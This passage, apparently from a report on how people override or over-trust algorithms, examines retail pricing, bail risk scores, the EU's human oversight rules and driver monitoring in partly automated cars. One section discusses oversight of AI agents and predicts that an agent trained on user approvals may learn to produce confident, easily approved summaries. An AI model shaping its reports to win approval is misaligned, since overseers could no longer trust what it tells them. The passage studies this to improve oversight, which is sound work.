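The real merchants passed this test. In the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants' adjustments added a variance of 2,361 but had a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's errors. The covariance counts twice, so the net change was about −1,768. The average squared error fell most for growth products, by 61%, and hardly changed for established ones.

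The extra profit also came mostly from the products that had earned the most the year before. The top tenth of the 17,476 products by that measure accounted for 66% of the total benefit, and the top three tenths for 107%. The second figure exceeds 100% because adjustments lost money in some of the lower groups. The chain could therefore have made slightly more, and saved its merchants a lot of work, by leaving the other 70% of products to the algorithm.

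Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts at nearly the same rate for high earners (82%) and low earners (79%). Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes, found a similar habit in laboratory experiments. People tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm already used reduced the problem.

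### Packers who took a larger box

A person may also overrule an algorithm because its plan is too much trouble to follow. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software designed to waste as little space as possible specifies which box packers should use, which items go in it and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures made packing slower.

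Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the software's recommendations. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution. For instance, the software didn't account for whether items could fold or be squashed, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer can't or doesn't want to carry out the plan exactly. A tight arrangement of many oddly shaped items may be possible on a computer but take several attempts by hand, and a larger box makes the job easier.

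The two causes call for different remedies. Alibaba could deal with information deviations by recording which items fold. Pressing packers to obey would make those cases worse, since the company would lose the smaller boxes. For complexity deviations, the researchers changed the advice:

1. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the packer is to switch an order to a larger box.
2. If the estimate is above 50%, the software marks the order as a target.
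3. For targeted orders, it recommends a larger box from the start.

To test this, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new. Among targeted orders, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new, a relative reduction of 19.3%. The average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the 19.3% as a cut in non-adherence in Alibaba's warehouses, but it applies only to the targeted orders. It is also less impressive than the time saved, because workers will comply more often if a company recommends what they were going to do anyway, even if nothing else improves. The drop in packing time is an actual improvement, and presumably happened because packers spent less time trying to fit orders into small boxes.

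The prediction was also less accurate than the 50% threshold suggests. With the old software, packers moved only 29.5% of the targeted orders to a larger box, so giving all of them more room uses extra cardboard. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the savings from fewer delays outweigh this cost, and that the new software could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

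Even with the new software, packers moved nearly a quarter of the targeted orders to a larger box. Some of them may have been right, for example if an item's recorded size was wrong. If others were only making the job easier, repeating the same remedy could make boxes larger than they should be. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider the redesign ad hoc, and have worked out how to account for the chance that people overrule a recommendation within the optimization itself.

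### Managers who wanted to sell everything

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, tried to change how its managers saw the advice, rather than changing the advice to suit them as the Alibaba researchers had done for their workers. At the end of each season, one manager per country decides every week how far to cut the prices of the remaining clothes. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. They tested it in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%.

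Zara expected managers to follow the tool voluntarily, because it could show them a successful trial and their bonuses rose with revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what managers did during the 2010 winter sales in 56 countries.

| | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the recommended price** | 61.0% | 46.4% |
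| **Set a lower price** | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| **Set a higher price** | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Typically, the tool recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. Before the tool existed, managers had cut prices when their weekly reports showed that the remaining stock would outlast the sales period at the current rate of sale. The new screen still prominently displayed how long the stock would last. For each extra week it would last, managers in own-store countries were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation.

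Selling everything and earning the most are different goals. With 100 shirts left, a manager might sell 70 at €15 and take €1,050, or sell 95 at €10 and take €950. The lower price looks successful because the rack is almost empty, and the extra €100 the shop might have taken at €15 isn't recorded anywhere.

The managers also had a motive much like the packers', because merging two groups of products left them fewer prices to set each week. Zara's rules let them do this by cutting the more expensive group to the cheaper one's price, after which the two had to share a price for the rest of the sale. In own-store countries, each additional price group made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to overrule the tool. Franchise managers, however, followed it slightly more often when they had more prices to set. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers may have seen the tool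 as meant for complicated cases, and that working apart from their peers may have made it easier to hand over control.

Zara made two changes to the screen. In 2011 it began showing the measure it wanted managers to maximize, which was clearance revenue divided by what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own result for the same week and product group a year earlier. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points compared with own-store countries. A manager who sees last year's score of 51 next to this year's 43 can tell that results have worsened, which the 43 alone would not show.

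Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. The comparison assumes that, without the change, adherence would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of country. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high and low scores drift back towards the average, but this wouldn't explain the overall rise.

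Revenue improved too, but the study didn't test both the manager's price and the tool's price for each override, so some of the managers' price cuts may have been good ones. The case for following the tool more often depends mainly on the earlier trial in Belgium and Ireland.

Even managers with useful information can make poor decisions when acting on it takes effort. The special issue's introduction also summarizes a 2025 study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues, in which managers could leave the current price unchanged with almost no effort. The algorithm exaggerated its recommendations to get them to act, but they still changed prices too rarely. They had information the algorithm lacked, but their inertia cost the hotels more than that information was worth. The researchers concluded that the hotels would do substantially better by letting the algorithm set all prices.

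### Blocking only the bad overrides

At Zalando, a large German online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price applies unless a manager overrides it. Managers step in only for products where they think they can do better, and their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. They could only lower a price and had to apply the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm sets a separate price for each. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the overrides by secretly blocking some at random, which left the algorithm's price in place.

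Their first experiment included only the less promising half of the overrides. They identified these by using the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. The second experiment covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of quality. The table shows the results for the products whose overrides the company blocked.

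| Effect of blocking | Less promising overrides, 15 days | All overrides, 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | +30% | +14% |
| **Units sold** | −65% | −39% |
| **Revenue** | −60% | −38% |
| **Profit** | +237% | No significant change |

(The 237% is probably so large because these products were making little profit to begin with. In one half of the first sample, they would have lost money overall with the overrides in place.)

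The average result of the second experiment hid a difference between overrides. Blocking the more promising half reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, though not by enough to rule out chance. Zalando could therefore earn more by using its forecasts to decide which overrides to let through than by accepting or rejecting them all. This filter predicts whether an override will increase profit, whereas the hospital program learned to predict which alerts doctors would override.

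The pricing system's forecasts could identify good overrides, and Huelden and colleagues think safety limits explain why the algorithm had not set those prices itself. Zalando restricts how far the algorithm can move a price in a week and how deep a discount it can set, in case a forecast is badly wrong. Managers can exceed these limits. When a manager who knows the fashion market wants a deeper cut and the forecast also favors it, the company has two reasons to think the cut is safe.

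Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, however. Managers often cut prices because they expect a style to go out of fashion and leave the company with unsold stock. Selling a coat at a small profit in October may be better than keeping it in the warehouse until March, but the discount could look like a mistake in a 15-day experiment. The merchant experiment, which lasted a year, is less open to this objection.

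A filter that relies on the company's forecasts may also reject an override that is right because of something missing from the data, such as a new trend. Zalando could check for this by letting through a small random share of the overrides that the filter would block and seeing how they perform, since it would otherwise never learn which rejected overrides would have made money.

Some employers require staff to follow the software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item, describes managers who bypassed staffing software because it lacked their knowledge of the warehouse floor. For example, it had recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in package numbers. An Amazon planning document called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". If Amazon enforces the software's decisions everywhere at once, it will have no warehouses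 left for comparison to test whether the managers were right.

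## Judges, risk scores and the legal duty to keep a human decider

Zalando could measure the value of its managers' price cuts by blocking some at random, but a court can hardly do that with a judge's rulings. American judges often receive an algorithm's advice when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, but they make the final decision. In one large city, an estimated nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. European law nevertheless requires that people be able to overrule high-risk AI systems, and accuracy is not the only argument for this requirement.

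### Kentucky's release default

A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used one in 2019, according to Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Kentucky's version, in use from March 2011 to mid-2013, was a checklist of twelve questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points for each answer. A defendant with the following answers, and no points on the other eight questions, would score 13 out of 24.

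| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Charged with a new offense while another case is pending | 7 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| **Total** | **13** |

Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the score, and the judge decided within minutes.

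In June 2011 a new state law required the call to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without *money bail*, a sum a defendant must post to leave jail. That recommendation would cover the defendant in the table. But if the officer also couldn't verify that this person had a means of support, one more point would raise the risk level to high, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

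A judge could override the recommendation with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail before the law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than below 14.

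Albright compared lower-risk and high-risk cases before and after the law, and found that release without money bail became about 50% more common in the lower-risk group. Judges had previously decided about a fifth of cases without hearing the risk level, so part of this rise may have come from the added information. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself still raised such releases by 30–40% among defendants near the cutoff.

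If judges had used the algorithm only for its predictions, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it contained no new facts about the defendant. Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would be blamed. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. After the law took effect, a judge could point out that the legislature had recommended the release.

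The recommendation seems to have mattered apart from the prediction. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, although judges must already have known that these people were low-risk. Blame is one explanation that fits, but there are others. Judges now had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, so some may have followed it because that was easier, and others may have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked.

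The change does not seem to have lasted. Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the law in 2018, found that release rates rose and then drifted back. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge overruled the release default about two-thirds of the time. Before the law, judges had denied such a release in 68% of lower-risk cases, so the median judge may have ended up denying it about as often as judges had before, although the two figures come from different samples.

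Judges also departed from the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get such a release. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

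This happened mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Much of the gap could therefore have arisen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but either way, some Black defendants stayed in jail while white defendants with the same score went home.

### What a jailed defendant would have done

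A court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases, just as the car-parts chain saw sales only for the parts it stocked. This *selective-labels problem* makes it hard to tell whether judges were right to overrule the algorithm.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again.

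| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 70 | 9 |
| **Only the judge** | 10 | 3 |
| **Only the algorithm** | 10 | Unknown |
| **Neither** | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 in 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate would be 9 in 80 (11%) if none of the ten people in the third row misbehaved, and 19 in 80 (24%) if all of them did. These records therefore can't show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better. Assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar scores doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score leaves out.

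*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. No one can observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Under the most extreme assumptions about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers narrowed this range by using differences between judges. The city's bail judges worked in rotating shifts, so among people arrested at about the same time it was close to random which judge a defendant got. Over many cases the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The estimate takes three steps:

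1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. If one judge released nearly all of them, that judge's cases show how nearly the whole group would behave. If no judge did, plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people they released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.
2. The result is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had if it had released everyone up to that cutoff. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.
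3. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's.

A positive difference means the judge chose less well than the algorithm. Because the two release rates match, a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets a difference of zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The algorithm in this city recommended detention only for defendants with the highest of six scores for the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They generally made their decision before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing itself usually took less than five minutes. The report gave them facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and any concerns of the officer who prepared it.

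For an estimated 90% of judges, the people they released had a higher misconduct rate than those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra offenses a year. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that if judges had released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those they actually released. By these estimates, releasing everyone would still have increased the total amount of misconduct, because judges released only 83% of defendants. Their decisions led to about 13.2 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with 14.7 if everyone had been released.

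Those extra 1.5 cases would have come from 17 jailed people, a rate of about 9%. Oddly, judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer on average than the ones they released. But the standard error on that 9% is about 6 points, so the true difference could be small.

The roughly 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it no less often than the others. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Luck doesn't explain the results, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half.

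Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they seem to have used the other facts differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

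The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They could not reliably measure how good any individual judge was, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would have trouble picking them.

### What a score leaves out

All these comparisons rate decisions by how low they keep misconduct for a given number of releases. That is a fair test in this city because the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. When offenses were weighted by their cost to society, since judges may care more about violence than about missed hearings, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

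The weaker judges also don't seem to have traded accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it.

The argument on the other side is that a score can only rank people by risk. It can't settle how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. In Kentucky, cutoffs of 4 and 14 were both consistent with the same predictions, and the legislature chose the higher one because it wanted fewer people in jail. A judge who set money bail for a defendant with 10 points may have accepted the prediction and disagreed only about the risk worth taking. It would be misleading to call that under-reliance, since the judge and the legislature disagree about policy and not about the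 facts. (A general preference for stricter bail still seems a poor reason to override a law that was meant to make bail less strict.)

A judge may have better reasons to depart from the risk score in an individual case. McKay describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. The twelve questions in Kentucky's risk assessment do not measure how jail would affect the defendant.

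Facts outside the data can also mislead the people who use them. The Intercept reports on another Kentucky man whom the authorities considered a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive from the house where he was living when police arrested him. That distance is weak evidence that someone will flee, and it resembles the out-of-state addresses that the weaker judges gave too much weight.

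Bail is also an unusually simple case, because judges have a single legal aim that researchers can measure. At sentencing, judges may weigh several aims at once, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to estimate what a judge's discretion adds. A judge who departs from a risk score at sentencing may misjudge the risk and still choose the right sentence.

### The right to disregard a machine

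Legislators who require a human decider can't count on that person to be more accurate than the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's output, watch for anomalies, and intervene. They must also stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Article 14 contains no similar warning about relying on it too little.

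There is a case for treating the two errors differently. A person who can't say no to a machine isn't overseeing it, and a faulty system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone fixes it. But a warning against over-reliance would not have helped most of the bail judges, whose overrides made their decisions worse. (International aviation rules go the other way for collision-avoidance orders, which outrank the controller's instructions.)

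Ben Green, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, has argued that oversight rules assume abilities that people lack. The rules work only if the overseer notices when the machine is wrong and otherwise leaves its advice alone. Most of the bail judges overrode advice they should have left alone, while the doctors and students went on trusting a heart-sound classifier because they didn't notice it was failing. If most overseers can do neither task, requiring a human overseer makes a system look safer without making it safer.

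In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) rejects human oversight of such systems more directly. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

Promising to defer to the algorithm would have improved the decisions of most of the bail judges. It would also have stopped the few who were better than the algorithm from overriding it, and a person who has promised to defer offers no protection if the system starts to fail. The proposal makes most sense where someone else is checking the system's results across many cases.

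A defender of oversight can reply to Green that those few judges show the task is possible, and that predicting each case better than the machine is only part of the job. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, say overseers should detect malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A judge who is poor at predicting arrests may still notice that a report describes the wrong person. That is a good reason to keep a judge in the process, but a weaker reason to let the judge overrule any recommendation on any grounds. The bail judges had that wider power, and only about six of the 62 used it well.

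Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, but they think this oversight wears people out. An agent's user has to follow a fast stream of plans and actions while approving one request after another, and after a while may stop reading what they approve. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and so becomes worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

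The last step is a prediction, and much of the evidence for the others comes from early studies, users' own accounts and older kinds of automation. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while a machine carries it out. Their answer seems right for someone who must approve every step, but less so for someone who reviews the finished work, one of the arrangements they recommend.

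Their remedies are mainly for people who approve too much. One is to track whether an overseer disagrees with the agent less often over time, which might be a sign of fatigue. This would have revealed little in the bail court, because good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A court could do something similar in training by giving judges a practice report with the score added up wrongly. It could not test their bail decisions this way, because nobody knows the right answer for any one defendant. To test those, it would have to assign real cases at random and compare the judges' results over several years, as Angelova and colleagues did.

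## Drivers told to watch the road

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver is told to keep watching the road and may have only seconds to notice when the car makes a mistake. The manufacturer relies on the driver to deal with whatever the automation misses, so the system has no backup if the driver stops watching. Cars therefore check on their drivers and prompt them, but recordings from three crashes show that these checks can reveal little about whether a driver is watching.

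### Watching and taking over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, *partial automation*, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over without warning. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2, although BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the car also monitors the road under certain conditions, and the driver may then look away but must take over when the car signals.

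A Level 3 driver has to obey an occasional request to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously, usually with nothing to do. Drivers are bad at this kind of monitoring, as are hospital staff who check a computer that is usually right. A Level 2 driver who looks away is both ignoring the car's correct instruction to watch and relying too much on its steering.

Manufacturers check on the driver in two main ways. One is to measure *torque*, the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The other is to point a camera at the driver's face and track the eyes. The table compares Autopilot in 2018 with the hands-free mode of BlueCruise in 2024.

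| | Autopilot, 2018 | BlueCruise, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | Torque on the wheel | Direction of gaze |
| **First prompt** | Visual, after up to 3 minutes without torque | After 5 seconds of looking away, usually visual with a chime |
| **If the driver doesn't respond** | Sounds 15 and 25 seconds later; the car begins to stop after 30 | Continuous sound and vibration; the car then slows to 6 mph or stops |
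| **What resets the timer** | A slight turn of the wheel, or use of the turn signal or a button on the wheel | A look at the windshield lasting 0.2 seconds |

If the driver does nothing, the car eventually acts, as an Airbus autopilot does when it follows a collision-avoidance order. But the small response in the last row is enough to keep the car from reaching that point.

### The Mountain View crash

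On 23 March 2018 a software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The car steered into the paved wedge between the lanes where an exit lane split off to the left. It no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph, and it hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver died in hospital. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

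The driver had nearly six seconds between the car's first move to the left and the impact, but he neither braked nor steered. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, because Tesla had not designed those systems to detect this kind of barrier. A strategy game was running on the driver's phone, and its data use was consistent with online play, but the logs can't show whether he was holding the phone.

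Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Early on, it gave the driver two visual prompts to put his hands on the wheel, one of which was followed by a sound. It gave none in the final 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. In the last minute, the car detected no torque on the wheel 43% of the time. None of this triggered a prompt because the car allowed up to three minutes with hands off the wheel.

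He also knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median "again this morning". On two earlier trips recorded in its data, the car steered left, apparently near the same spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected it within two seconds. Calibrated trust requires knowing where a system fails, but that knowledge protects drivers only if they notice when they reach that place.

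The board concluded that the driver was probably distracted by the game and relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring contributed. It pointed out that a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver's attention is. (It also found that he would probably have survived if the highway authorities had promptly repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier.)

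More broadly, the board criticized the assumption that drivers would follow instructions. Tesla's manual described where drivers should use Autopilot, but the software let them turn it on wherever it could detect lane markings. Tesla told the board that the driver decides where to use it, and that it is safe if the driver stays attentive. The board replied that relying on drivers to be attentive at all times had produced "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system".

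Tesla already had evidence of that misuse. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The board then asked six manufacturers to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. By the time of the Mountain View report, only Tesla had not officially responded.

Tesla shortened the intervals after the Mountain View crash. At 90 mph, a driver would now get a prompt after 10 seconds without applying torque to the steering wheel, but the car travels a quarter of a mile in that time. The board doubted that this was fast enough to prevent most crashes, since federal investigators had found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to notice and react.

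### Learning to nudge the wheel

More frequent prompts also give drivers more practice at answering them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, tested what drivers learn from this practice. For *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Malay Mail (2024) reported that they answered a reminder in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

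Quartz reported that between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after each reminder ended. A company that tracked only the escalated warnings might miss this and think its drivers were becoming more attentive. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that drivers may learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

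The torque sensor contributed to this habit. In about half of the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Nudging the wheel was a sensible response to these nuisance alerts, but the same nudge also stops a justified alert, and the driver doesn't have to look up to do it.

In a second IIHS study, 29 volunteers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month and were distracted for about 30% of the time they had it on. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* summarizes an earlier study of the same system. Volunteers in that study were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

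These groups were all small, and a volunteer in a borrowed car may behave differently from an owner. But more recent research has found similar behavior. The board's later report on BlueCruise cites a 2025 study of everyday driving in which cars that required hands on the wheel gave a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Another 2025 study found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer version of a system than with an older version from the same manufacturer, because the newer one could steer for longer without interruption.

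### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. It reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. In the filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings.

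The recall was a software update that Tesla sent to the cars wirelessly. According to Teslarati, its measures included extra checks on drivers who used Autopilot's steering outside controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Suspension is more promising than another reminder because drivers can't restore the feature immediately by nudging the wheel, but it still depends on the car detecting the inattention.

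In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a *recall query* into whether the update had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) also reports that at least 20 updated cars had crashed, and that when NHTSA tested a car with its driver-facing camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

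The test result is much stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, because it suggests that the update did not make the warnings start earlier when the car was operating without its camera. Some crashes would happen among two million cars even with an excellent remedy, so judging the update by crashes would require comparing crash rates before and after it.

By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its query by early December 2026.

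### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise monitored drivers with an eye-tracking camera, which should be harder to fool than a torque sensor. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* had both rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the drivers avoided the camera's prompts just before the crashes.

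In San Antonio, the driver was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking away from the road. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each look at the road restarted its five-second timer.

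Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a prompt, watching the road only 4% of the time. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter requirement for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at once or for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds.

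Under a stricter rule, BlueCruise would have warned him more, but that might not have prevented the crash. It prompted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. At the second prompt he was nearly 900 ft from the stopped car, and within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward for the last five seconds before the crash. She was impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position and look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield.

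Ford's cars were also poorly equipped to stop by themselves in these conditions. Ford had designed their cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and make the car brake needlessly. Ford told the board that it would not expect automatic emergency braking to react reliably to a stationary car at night and at high speed. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff. Ford had a good reason to avoid needless braking, but its choice left drivers as the main defense in a situation that few of them would know the car could not handle.

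The board asked Ford to warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford's spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported. That is consistent with the board's findings, since a camera can work as designed and still fail to detect an inattentive driver.

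The board also wants manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers involved, so that the systems depend less on prompts. It cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver and hold the center of the lane less precisely, which leads drivers to notice small deviations and stay more engaged. This works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and it requires manufacturers to accept slightly worse steering than the car is capable of.

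Since July 2026 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns them when they are distracted. The United States has no equivalent standard, though NHTSA presented early research towards one in November 2025.

### How long a takeover takes

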